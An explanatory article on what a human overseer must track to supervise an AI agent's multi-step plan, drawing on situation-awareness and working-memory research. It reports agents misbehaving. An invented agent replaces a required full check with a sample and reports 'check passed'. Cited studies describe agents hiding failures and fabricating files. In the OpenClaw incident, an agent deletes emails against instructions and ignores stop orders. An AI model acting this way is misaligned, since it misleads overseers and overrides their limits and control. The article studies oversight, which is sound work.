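# What a human overseer must keep track of to supervise an AI agent's multi-step plan

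## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent's multi-step plan?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. It may search the web, edit files, run programs or place orders. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While a chatbot returns one answer to one question, an agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions between the request and the result, and some of them, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, are hard to undo.

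The overseer, often the user who made the request, monitors these actions and can correct, stop or approve them. In 2025 a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law to work out what such oversight involves. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by the seminar's organizers, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, with the aim of sufficiently reducing risk. Effective oversight, on their account, depends on four things: epistemic access (the overseer can find out what matters about the situation), causal power (the overseer can change what happens), self-control and fitting intentions. A stop button gives the overseer causal power. Epistemic access is harder to provide when actions come quickly and each makes sense only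 in light of earlier ones. It is also the condition that depends most directly on human memory and attention.

### How an agent works through a request

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, connects it to tools and manages the exchange. The cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. The scaffold gives the model the person's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools.
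2. The model produces a plan. This may be a list of steps that the person can read, or only a sentence or two about what to try first.
3. The model names a tool and the inputs for it, and the scaffold runs the tool.
4. The scaffold adds the tool's output (a search result, an error message, the contents of a file) to the text that the model has received so far.
5. The model produces its next action from this longer text. If the output was unexpected, it may also add, drop or reorder steps in the plan.

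The last three steps repeat until the model reports that the task is finished, the agent reaches a limit on time or cost, or it stops to ask the person something.

Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to move 40,000 customer records to a new database and merge the duplicates. The agent plans to back up the old database, copy the records, merge duplicates, connect the website to the new database and delete the old one. Copying fails for 212 records with an unusual date format, so the agent writes a small program to convert the dates and runs the copy again. Nine records still fail, so it puts them in a separate file and moves on to merging. The manager read a five-step plan, but it now has at least seven steps, and one of them, dealing with the nine records, is recorded only as a line in a log. The manager also needs more than "step three of five" to describe the execution state,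 meaning which steps are done, running, failed, skipped or waiting and what condition they have left things in.

An error in one step of this chain can carry into later steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss "tool hallucination", in which an agent invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong inputs or misreports what the tool returned. If the shop's agent misread a failed backup as a successful one, the copying and merging would still go ahead, and the manager would see nothing wrong until someone needed the backup. Mitchell and colleagues add that many agents divide the work among several model-driven components (a planner, an executor, an evaluator), whose exchanges can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output.

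*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, likens the typical multi-hour task to repeated debugging, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. METR is describing the work itself, but a supervisor presumably needs the same context. An overseer who checks the fortieth action without having followed the previous thirty-nine may be unable to tell a sensible workaround from a mistake.

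### Where a person can step in

A person can set limits before the run starts. The shop manager might let the agent read both databases freely but forbid it to delete anything without permission. Mitchell and colleagues call such rules "bounded autonomy specifications" and recommend them because they reserve the overseer's attention for decisions that need human judgement. If the agent shows its plan, the person can also read and approve it, which takes about a minute for five steps. But the approval covers only the steps as written, which didn't include the date conversion or the nine leftover records.

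During the run, the overseer can watch the trace (the agent's displayed record of its reasoning, actions and results) and interrupt, or the agent can stop at certain points and ask for approval. In her contribution to Langer and colleagues' report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves what the system produces, from a human "on the loop", who monitors it and may intervene. A person overseeing an agent can be in both positions within ten minutes. After the run, the overseer can review the result.

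Mitchell and colleagues argue that a final review, which requires little knowledge of how the agent reached its result, is not enough. People do not reliably catch AI systems' errors by inspecting outputs, and some agent actions do damage before there is any output to inspect. Testing in advance is also not enough, because nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and testing multi-step behaviour costs much more than testing single answers. They conclude that someone has to judge the agent's operations during the run. This seems right for irreversible actions. It is less clearly right for work that a person can check fully and easily at the end, such as a short calculation with a known answer, where an overseer could reasonably ignore most of the trace.

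Some of these opportunities to step in demand more of the overseer than others. Setting limits requires foresight but no tracking. An approval request late in a run can require a great deal of tracking, even when the request is one line long. To answer "Delete the old database?" sensibly, the manager needs to know whether the backup worked, whether the nine records are safe and whether the website still reads from the old database. The manager may have learned those facts at three different times, or not at all.

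### Situation awareness and working memory

Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate complex machinery, have a term for what the manager needs at that moment. Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date grasp of a changing situation. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer whose early work concerned fighter pilots, and it has three levels:

- Perception: noticing the relevant elements of the situation. The manager sees that nine records failed to copy.
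- Comprehension: understanding what those elements mean for the goal at hand. The manager realizes that these nine customers now exist only in the old database and in a side file.
- Projection: foreseeing what will happen next. The manager expects that deleting the old database will leave the side file as the only copy, and that nothing in the remaining plan will load it.

Each level builds on the one below, though a person can stop short at any of them. Someone may read every line of a trace and still fail to see what it implies. Endsley also treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, distinct from the process of acquiring it, so a person who watches a screen attentively but comes away with the wrong picture lacks situation awareness. Situation awareness also differs from a mental model, which is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works. The manager's mental model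 might include the fact that agents sometimes skip records that cause errors, while situation awareness is knowing that this agent has skipped nine of them today.

(AI researchers use the very similar phrase "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, for example whether it is undergoing a test. That is a separate subject. In the human-factors sense the awareness belongs to the person.)

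Working memory is the information a person can keep in mind and use at one moment, a handful of items at most. People rely on it to remember the start of a sentence while reading the end, or to carry a number from one screen to another. These items fade or are replaced by new ones within seconds unless the person keeps attending to them. Long-term memory holds what a person has learned and experienced, from the meaning of "database" to what happened at breakfast, and can keep it for years without continued effort. People constantly use the two together. The manager uses long-term memory to know what a backup is for, and working memory to hold "backup unconfirmed, nine records missing, website not yet moved" while deciding about the deletion.

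The distinction matters when describing what an overseer must "keep in mind", because nobody holds a three-hour run in working memory. What the agent did two hours ago is either in the overseer's long-term memory, in a log they can check, or no longer available to them. The overseer relies on working memory when making a decision, because they have to bring several of these facts together and compare them.

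### The claim about current interfaces

A position paper by Mitchell and Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi of the research institute Data & Society lists what effective oversight requires of a user who approves an agent's actions. The user has to assess each decision point as an expert in the task would, anticipate and guard against unintended outcomes, track the multi-step plan, move between scattered sources of information, and maintain an understanding of the agent's goals, current execution state and prior actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that this is "a working memory and contextual awareness load" for which current interfaces are not designed. They cite an interview study of software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues in support, but report no experiment of their own.

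The sentence combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that a competent overseer needs the goals, the state and the history. The second is that keeping all of this available puts a serious load on working memory. The third is that the screens and messages of today's agents leave that load on the person. If the manager's screen showed a reliable line next to the deletion request reading "9 records not yet loaded; backup not verified", the manager would need the information just as much but would have to hold much less in memory. So studies of memory alone cannot settle the claim about interfaces, nor can a study of interfaces by itself show how much a person is able to hold.

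Mitchell and colleagues define situation awareness as the perception and comprehension of relevant states of the environment, which leaves out Endsley's projection level. Yet their own list includes anticipating unintended outcomes, which is projection. This level may matter most for someone supervising a plan, since an overseer can prevent only the steps that the agent has not yet taken.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a user must authorize, and that judging a returned document does not compare with maintaining situation awareness "across a multi-step plan executing in real time". The difference is real, but how much it adds to the overseer's workload needs to be measured, and on this point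 they offer only an argument and some self-reports.

They partly agree with the objection that better explanations, traces and audit logs will solve the problem, and they propose several interface changes themselves. But they hold that tools cannot fully solve it, because people rarely engage with every detail and explanations can be wrong. They also argue more broadly that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. The narrower claim about memory and interfaces does not depend on that argument, because a fresh and fully skilled overseer could still lose track of the nine records.

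### Longer tasks and a legal duty

The overseer's load presumably grows with the length of the work that people hand over, which has increased fast. The standard measure is METR's time horizon. Testers give agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long each would take a human expert. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human completion time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

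Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. Such lengths are hard to measure. Lee notes that the interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It later called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks, along with more open-ended ones on which the models did worse. METR's staff found none of the evaluations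 designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The most important caveat for an overseer is METR's warning that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. If that ratio holds for week-long tasks (METR does not say that it does), an agent would finish a week of human work in perhaps a day. The overseer would then have fewer actions to follow than if a person had done the work, but much less time to follow them.

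The EU's AI Act will soon make some of this supervision compulsory for "high-risk" systems. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can effectively oversee these systems while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand a system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and detect anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system "in a safe state".

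These duties do not apply yet. Under an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Many agents, very likely including the shop manager's, will fall outside both groups, and Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the Act does not require private end-users to carry out oversight.

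Where Article 14 does apply, it contains no mention of plans, execution states or earlier actions, and Lauber-Rönsberg observes that the Act has few specifications on technical design. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks in general contain little on whether overseers can realistically meet such requirements at each decision point. The duty to provide a safe halt, for example, is difficult to meet. One working group at the Dagstuhl seminar asked whether a self-driving car always has a safe state to go to, and another asked what the term could mean for systems that do not operate in real time. An agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe state to stop in. If the manager stops it after it has connected the website but before it has loaded the last nine records, those customers are left without accounts, so the manager has to know which steps the agent has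 completed before stopping it.

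## What does an overseer need to know at each step?

The information an overseer needs depends on the decision they have to make. The shop manager needs several facts to approve a deletion, but hardly any to approve a harmless web search. Human-factors researchers identify these needs with a method that Endsley, in *Determining SA Requirements*, calls goal-directed task analysis. An analyst lists the goals a person must reach in a job, the decisions those goals require, and the information the person needs to make each decision well. Designers can then judge whether a display supplies that information.

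### From goals to information

Endsley and her colleague Debra Jones wrote instructions for the method, which appear in Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005). The analyst begins with one overall goal (for an Army operations officer, to plan and execute the mission) and divides it into main goals, usually three to six, and then into subgoals. The analyst writes the decisions for each subgoal as questions, then lists the information needed to answer each question, sorted into perception, comprehension and projection.

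A decision, in this sense, requires a person to put several facts together, so Jones and Endsley normally exclude yes-or-no questions. For example, they count how the enemy's options will affect friendly objectives as a decision, but not whether the commander has enough information about those options. They aren't strict about this, since their own chart for an Army intelligence officer includes "Can I safely deploy my assets?" The rule is still useful for agents because approval requests are usually yes-or-no questions. When an agent asks "Delete the old database?", the manager has to answer yes or no, but the decision is closer to "What would we lose if the agent did this now, and could we get it back?"

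When an analyst asks experts what they need to know, they tend to name raw data. A pilot, for example, will mention altitude. If the analyst asks why, the pilot will explain that he uses it to judge how far the aircraft has strayed from its assigned height and how much room there is above the ground, which are both comprehension. The analyst also works in the other direction, asking an officer who wants to know "enemy strengths" what facts would go into that judgement. The levels are only an aid to thinking, and the same item can fit more than one. The separation between two aircraft, for instance, is comprehension if it means their distance now and projection if it means their distance further along their paths.

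The analyst lists the information without mentioning the equipment that supplies it. Pilots navigate differently in automated and older cockpits, but in both they need to know their location and their deviation from the intended course. Haffaci (2021) used the method with ship pilots for a similar reason. It describes what the pilot has to decide and know, whereas ordinary task analysis describes what the pilot does. This difference matters for agents because an analyst who started from today's screens would list whatever a trace already displays, and might never notice that a necessary fact is missing.

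The method is laborious and partly subjective, as Jones and Endsley admit. They recommend interviewing experts individually for no more than two hours at a time, and a complex job can take ten sessions. A larger group then looks for errors and omissions. If one expert never uses an item but others do, the item stays. The finished list therefore covers everything that someone in the job might need. This is more than any one person needs at one moment, so the list's length is a poor measure of the load on memory.

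### Seven things to track

Applied to the overseer of an agent, the method yields seven items, at least as a draft of the kind that Jones and Endsley would take into an interview for correction. (Chen and colleagues' model of agent transparency sorts the information an agent should display by the same three levels.)

The overseer needs to know the user's goal and any limits on how the agent may pursue it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) points out that an agent that misunderstands the goal may waste money and time or cause harmful side effects. In classical planning, an older branch of AI, a user can state a goal as conditions that hold when the work is finished, such as "every customer is in the new database". A limit like "delete nothing until I have checked it" applies to the steps along the way, so an overseer who inspects only the end state can miss a breach. The overseer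 needs both perception, which here means having the instruction available, and comprehension, which means seeing that it applies to the current action. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that giving an agent only a high-level goal may lower people's awareness and make them less likely to notice that they need to intervene, though it raises this as a matter for research.

An overseer must perceive the current plan and comprehend what its revisions mean. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) represents a plan as steps joined by prerequisites. In its tests, a user can cancel a step partway through a project, give it different prerequisites or drop one of them. A plain list of steps would show only the cancellation. If someone drops the rule that deletion must wait for a check, both steps stay on the list in the same order,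 but nothing prevents the deletion from running first. The overseer is even worse off when the agent revises its own plan, because the overseer didn't choose the change.

An overseer tracks execution state, or what has happened to each step, mostly through perception. Zhang and colleagues label each step as to do, blocked, done or cancelled. A step counts as done only if there is a receipt, meaning a record that the agent carried it out. The agent's own statement that it has finished doesn't count. These four labels are enough for their tests, where a step either happened or didn't. In real work, a step may stop halfway, or the agent may do something easier instead, and the label "done" can hide either problem.

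Knowing what the agent has already done is also a matter of perception, but understanding the side effects requires comprehension. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents may silently edit or delete files, and even a recorded action can do more than its name suggests. For example, a command that tidies phone numbers might also strip the country codes. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) add that a correct tool call does not show that anyone authorized the action or that it produced the desired result. The overseer needs to know what changed, which a list of commands shows only indirectly.

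Assumptions are harder to see, because an agent that fills a gap in its instructions may leave no event in the log. Recognizing an assumption and what depends on it is part of comprehension. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* gives the example of a user who mentions a Peter Clark when several people have that name. The agent could ask which one, or it could pick the one in the user's own discipline. Picking saves the user a question and will often be right, but the log would then name one Peter Clark without showing that there were others. Asking the agent for its reasons afterwards may not help much. Mitchell and colleagues report that it can be impossible in practice to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed a plan, and that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

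Dependencies are the later steps that rely on the present one. Like the separation between aircraft, they fall under both comprehension and projection. Zhang and colleagues write a plan as a set of steps V and a set of pairs E, where the pair (u, v) means that step v requires step u. To find what a mistake in u could affect, an overseer can follow the pairs forward to every step that requires u, then to every step that requires those, and so on. This is easy for software but tedious for a person. It can also miss some effects, because the pairs record only which steps must happen earlier, and a step can meet all its prerequisites and still destroy something that a later step uses.

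Finally, the overseer needs projection, the ability to foresee what happens next, including the agent's next action and its effects. An accurate record of the plan is not always a good guide to that action. Zhang and colleagues had agents run procurement projects in conversation with a scripted user. Without step-by-step reasoning at each turn, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without error when it had only the conversation to go by, and 55% when it also received an exact checklist at every turn. In one run, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. The agent acknowledged that the checklist marked the step as done, then did it again. Reasoning at each turn fixed such failures only for a frontier model, so the problem may matter less with the best agents. With weaker agents, an overseer who sees a step marked "done" cannot assume that the agent won't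 repeat it.

### An invented example

In an invented, longer version of the shop's migration, the agent is moving 40,000 customer records to a new database in 12 steps. In the opening message, the manager wrote, "Keep the old table until a full check has passed." (A table is the part of a database that holds the records.) Two hours later, at step 9, the agent sends this request: "Check passed (1,000 records). Delete the old customer table?"

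The right answer depends on five facts:

| Fact | Where the manager could find it | In the request? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old table must stay until a full check has passed | Opening message | No | Perception |
| The agent replaced the full check with a sample | Agent's reasoning at step 8, in the trace | No | Comprehension |
| The sample covered 1,000 records | Request, and the log of step 8 | Yes | Perception |
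| Step 4 gave every copied record a new customer number | Log of step 4 | No | Comprehension |
| The undo procedure in step 11 needs the old table | Program file written for step 11 | No | Projection |

The request contains one of the five facts, and the words "check passed" make the manager less likely to suspect another. The manager could find the other four, which are neither secret nor technically difficult, in four different places.

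The sample covered 2.5% of the 40,000 records. If it was random and 40 records were damaged, each damaged record had a 97.5% chance of being left out. The chance that the sample missed all 40 is about 0.975 to the power of 40, or 36%. A clean sample therefore makes widespread damage unlikely, but it is weak evidence against damage to a few dozen customers' records.

Because step 4 changes the customer numbers, the old table is the only place where the shop can look up the old numbers that customers have on their invoices and in emails. Deleting the table also makes the full check impossible, because nothing is left to compare the new records with. Step 10 connects the invoicing system to the new database, and if that goes wrong, step 11 is supposed to restore the old arrangement from the same table, which the agent deleted two steps earlier. An overseer who reads each step alone could miss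 these problems, because each step looks reasonable by itself.

The manager can refuse knowing only two of the five facts: the original instruction and the agent's substitution of a sample, which means the condition hasn't been met. A manager who remembers the instruction but takes "check passed" at face value would probably approve. Approving responsibly takes more knowledge than refusing, because any one of several facts could be a reason to say no and the manager has to rule out all of them. The manager also needs all five to write a useful reply, such as "Run the full check, save the old customer numbers, and move the deletion to the end."

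### Three versions of the state

The example assumed that the logs were right. In practice an overseer has to deal with three versions of the state: the actual condition of the files, databases and accounts; the agent's record of that condition; and the overseer's own beliefs about it. Zhu and Cai similarly divide an agent into a model, the software around it, the environment it acts on and the person or institution that delegates the task.

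The agent's record can differ from the actual state because the model misread a tool's output or because something changed later. If an employee adds a customer to the old table after the agent has copied it, the agent's count is out of date although the agent made no mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures by presenting unsupported results, replacing sources they couldn't reach or fabricating files. Zhu and Cai hold that verification must compare the observed state with the objective rather than rely on the same model's answer about whether it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues require receipts, which in their main tests are lines in the agent's reply with the right completion code and work-order number. Such a receipt establishes that the agent booked the step, but not that the work was sound.

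An overseer can be wrong about what the agent did even when the log is accurate. The log entry for step 8 might be "sample check, 1,000 records, no errors", while the manager, who saw only the word "passed", believes the agent compared every record. Reading the log would correct that mistake.

Rereading the log would not help when the log and the manager's belief agree but are both wrong. Suppose a mistyped name made the agent compare the new table with itself. The check passes, the log records the pass, and a careful manager becomes more confident with each rereading. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking the agent's summaries against raw action logs, which would expose a summary that misdescribes the run. In this case the summary matches the log, and the manager could find the error only by looking at the two databases.

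The manager's belief can also be correct while the agent's record is wrong. This happens if the manager repairs a record by hand, and the agent may later overwrite the repair.

### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026 the three versions diverged when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. According to her posts, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began removing messages without asking and continued after Yue ordered it several times from her phone to stop. She then ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and shut down its processes. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability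 laundering'*, and Krebs on Security (2026) give the same outline, also from Yue's posts.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long run fills that window, the software compresses the earlier text so that the agent can continue. Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger this and that her instruction was lost in the process. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, so her belief that the agent would wait for her was reasonable and, as far as anyone knows, had been true until then. Messages were now disappearing while the model, by her account, worked from text that no longer included her instruction to wait.

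The cause is uncertain. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but Windows Central quotes her as saying that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes both the event and the explanation to her. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is only weak evidence against compaction, because her question had just repeated the instruction and the model could have produced the same reply from the question alone.

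Accounts differ even on how much damage the agent did. Its message to Yue mentioned hundreds of emails "bulk-trashed and archived". The AI Incident Database describes an agent that "attempted to delete" emails, while the Tom's Hardware headline, *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, implies that the whole inbox was deleted. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who told a conference in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". An archived email is still in the account, and most mail services keep trashed ones for a while, so these accounts describe quite different losses.

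Yue didn't know that the agent was no longer working under her instruction. The item on goals and constraints therefore includes both what the limits are and whether they still bind the agent, since an overseer needs to know both. Zhu and Cai warn against treating conversation context, a saved task record and lasting authority as interchangeable. Yue's limit existed only in the conversation. Afterwards the agent wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to present a plan and get approval before acting. The file outlasts the conversation, but the model still receives the rule as text and may not follow it. In the procurement tests of Zhang and colleagues, the agent that scored 55% with an exact checklist reached 98% when separate software supplied the status of the requested step and blocked any forbidden action. If the agent had lacked permission to delete or archive mail in Yue's account,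 the messages would have stayed where they were, whatever the compaction had removed.

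## How much can a person hold in mind at once?

Most adults can hold about four separate items in working memory when they cannot group or rehearse them, and probably fewer when the items keep changing. These estimates come mostly from laboratory tests with digits, coloured squares and other material that means little to participants. People can hold much more material from a field they know well. Whether an overseer can follow an agent's plan therefore depends partly on how familiar the plan is.

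### From seven items to about four

Popular accounts usually say that a person can hold seven things in mind, a number taken from George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller, a psychologist, compared different kinds of experiment that happened to give similar numbers. In one kind, a person hears a single tone and says which of a known set of tones it was. Listeners' performance levels off at about 2.5 bits of information per judgement, which is equivalent to telling about six tones apart without error (2 to the power of 2.5 is 5.7). This limit has little to do with how many things a person can remember, since the listener has only one tone to judge.

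Another kind measures the span of immediate memory. The experimenter reads out a list and the person repeats it in order. People typically manage about seven decimal digits, nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or five one-syllable words. A decimal digit carries more than three times as much information as a binary digit, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, someone who could repeat nine binary digits would manage fewer than three decimal digits. Miller concluded that the span depends on the number of chunks. A chunk is a group of items that long-term knowledge lets a person hold as one, and it can contain a lot of information or a little. The letters S, Q and L are three items to most people but one to a programmer who knows the database language SQL. Miller also described a researcher who taught himself to convert runs of binary digits into larger numbers as he heard them, and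 could then repeat about 40 binary digits.

Miller ended by suspecting that the many sevens he had collected were "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" rather than a constant of the human mind. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, argues that Miller's joke about sevens may have done some harm, because for about 40 years psychologists did little work on the number of items people can hold, perhaps for fear of ridicule.

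Visual experiments gave a lower number. In Luck and Vogel's *The capacity of visual working memory for features and conjunctions* (1997), people looked at up to twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second. The screen went blank for just under a second, then the squares came back, sometimes with one in a different colour. People rarely missed the change with three squares or fewer, and did steadily worse as the number increased. Their accuracy was consistent with holding about four colours in mind.

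Luck and Vogel also used bars that differed in several features at once, including colour and orientation. People did about as well when any of four features might change as when only one could, which suggested that they were holding sixteen features across four objects. If memory for plans worked the same way, a manager who could hold four steps could also hold the details of each without remembering fewer steps. Later work casts doubt on this. Luria and Vogel (2011) describe the objections that it isn't clear the result extends to much more complex objects, and that several studies have found people don't hold two features of the same type, such as two colours on one object, as a single unit. Other experiments have found that accuracy falls as people have to remember more features, although the number of objects also makes a difference.

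In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of experiments and put the general limit at about four chunks, with most adults between three and five. He rejected seven because people who repeat a list of digits usually say them silently to themselves and group them. He therefore looked for tests that made this difficult, such as having people repeat an irrelevant word while they memorize, or stopping a list without warning so that they cannot prepare. Similarly, when people track several discs moving among other identical discs, they can usually follow three to five. The weak point in Cowan's case is that counting chunks depends on the experimenter's judgement of what participants treated as one chunk, which is hard to observe.

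Cowan's method for calculating capacity from a test of visual memory is simple. Suppose the display has N items, the person holds K of them, and the experimenter then asks whether one particular item has changed. With probability K/N the person remembers that item and answers correctly. Otherwise the person guesses, and says "changed" with some probability g. The proportion of real changes that the person reports is then

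H = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g

and the proportion of false reports, when nothing has changed, is

F = (1 − K/N) × g.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives H − F = K/N, so K = N × (H − F). Someone who sees eight squares, reports 60% of the changes and reports a change 10% of the time when nothing changed has a capacity of 8 × (0.6 − 0.1), or four squares.

### Slots or a shared resource

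This calculation is valid only if a person either remembers an item properly or doesn't remember it at all. The slot theory makes this assumption, with working memory having a small fixed number of places. According to its main rival, the resource theory, people can spread a limited resource over any number of items, but they remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

To compare the theories, researchers ask people to reproduce a remembered colour on a continuous colour wheel. A 2008 experiment by Zhang and Luck favours the slot theory. People with more than about three colours to remember made more random guesses, but they reproduced the colours they did remember about as precisely as when they had fewer to remember. Bays and Husain found evidence for the resource theory in the same year. People's memory for the position and orientation of objects became less precise as soon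 as they had two objects to remember instead of one, and they kept more detail for an object they were attending to.

The slot and resource theories can each explain the other's main result. If a person with several slots uses two or three of them for copies of the same item, memory will be most exact when there are few items. And a guess that looks random could come from a memory so inexact that it is almost useless. In *Representation and computation in visual working memory*, a 2024 review, Bays, Schneegans, Ma and Brady report that different types of mathematical models have converged on shared principles linking capacity to variability and uncertainty, and that people have some sense of how uncertain their own memories are. Bays and Ma are prominent supporters of the resource theory, so slot theorists might describe the dispute differently.

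The two theories suggest different failures in an overseer. If working memory has a fixed number of slots, the manager of the shop may not remember at all that the agent checked only a sample. If working memory is a limited resource spread across items, the manager may remember only that "there was some sort of check", which could be worse because the manager may take that as enough. This is speculative, since nobody can say what it would mean to remember "a sample of 1,000 records" with half the normal precision. Both theories predict that a person will have trouble holding more than a handful of unrelated facts in mind.

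People may also have more than one working memory store. Stein and Garland (1993), in *Air Traffic Controller Working Memory*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reject the idea of a single store with a single limit. They cite experiments by Klapp and Netick in which two tasks interfered with each other more when both involved spoken or verbal material than when one was verbal and the other spatial. An agent's trace consists almost entirely of text, so reading the next entry is likely to interfere with the facts the overseer is silently repeating.

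### Keeping track of things that change

An overseer has to remember that step 6 was running, then failed, then ran again and finished, whereas lists and coloured squares stay the same while people remember them. In 1960 the psychologists Douwe Yntema and Gayle Mueser began studying memory for changing information with what researchers now call the keeping-track task. Participants receive a series of messages, each of which gives a new value for one variable. At unpredictable moments the experimenter interrupts to ask for one variable's current value.

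Schoppek's *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (2000) describes how Yntema and Mueser had participants track either many attributes of one object or the same attribute of many objects. Participants did worse with many objects. Yntema and Mueser attributed this to interference, because people easily confuse the values of different variables when all the values come from the same set. But their comparison changed the number of objects and the number of attributes at the same time.

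In a 1997 experiment that Schoppek describes in detail, Venturino separated the effect of how many things people track from the effect of how similar those things are. A hundred people kept track of two, four or six values describing fire engines. A new value arrived every seven seconds, and 15 questions interrupted a series of 75 to 105 updates. For some people each value was of a different kind, such as the number of firefighters on one engine and the location of another. For others all the values were of the same kind. Whether the values were of the same kind accounted for 15% of the variation in performance, and the number of engines for only 1%. Adding more values hurt performance much more when they were all of the same kind.

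Schoppek then built a mathematical model of the experiment. Its starting point is that every update leaves a separate trace in memory, including updates that are now out of date. If there are n variables and each update changes one of them at random, the chance that a value is still current after k more updates is (1 − 1/n) to the power of k. With six variables and three more updates, this is 58%. The odds that a person can retrieve a trace are 2r/√L, where r is the number of times the person has rehearsed it and L is its age in seconds. When all n variables are of the same kind, the model multiplies the chance of retrieval by (1/n + 0.5) to allow for interference. The best fit came with 12 rehearsals per update. Putting that value into the equations gives roughly these error rates when each value belongs to a different engine:

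| Values to track | Errors when each is a different kind | Errors when all are the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 17% | 37% |
| 6 | 19% | 46% |

These figures are the model's predictions, not counts of the mistakes people made. For the conditions with many engines, Schoppek reports that the model typically differs from Venturino's data by four percentage points, and the model predicts too many errors with only two values. Even so, the difference between the columns is large, and six values of different kinds were easier to track than four of the same kind.

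In 44% of the mistakes, people gave the variable's previous value. These answers took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.3 seconds for other wrong answers. Altmann (2000) compares the problem to forgetting where you parked this morning because of all the other places you have parked. A person who quickly remembers an old value may have little reason to doubt it, although speed isn't a measure of confidence.

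The usual way of showing an agent's progress has the features that made the task hard in Yntema's experiments. A 12-step plan in which each step is marked "to do", "blocked", "done" or "cancelled" has many variables, all with the same few possible states. In a 1963 summary of his experiments, Yntema recommended that an operator have few variables with many possible states, that each variable have its own exclusive set of states, and that no variable change more often than necessary. An agent that fails at a step and retries it several times also breaks the last of these rules.

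Stein and Garland read Yntema's work as showing that a controller does better with a few aircraft that each have many attributes than with many aircraft that each have few. Venturino's result suggests that most of this advantage comes from the attributes having different kinds of values, and little from having fewer aircraft. For agents, this would mean that combining 12 steps into three stages might help less than hoped if the stages still used the same four labels.

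More encouragingly for overseers, Yntema also found that orderly relations among the present states of different variables could help people a great deal, at least in the extreme cases he tested. Plans have such relations. If step 9 is done, steps 1 to 8 are normally done too, so the overseer has to remember one fact, where a participant in Venturino's experiment would have had to remember nine. This advantage disappears when the agent skips steps or runs them in a different order, because the overseer can no longer infer from the current step which earlier steps are done.

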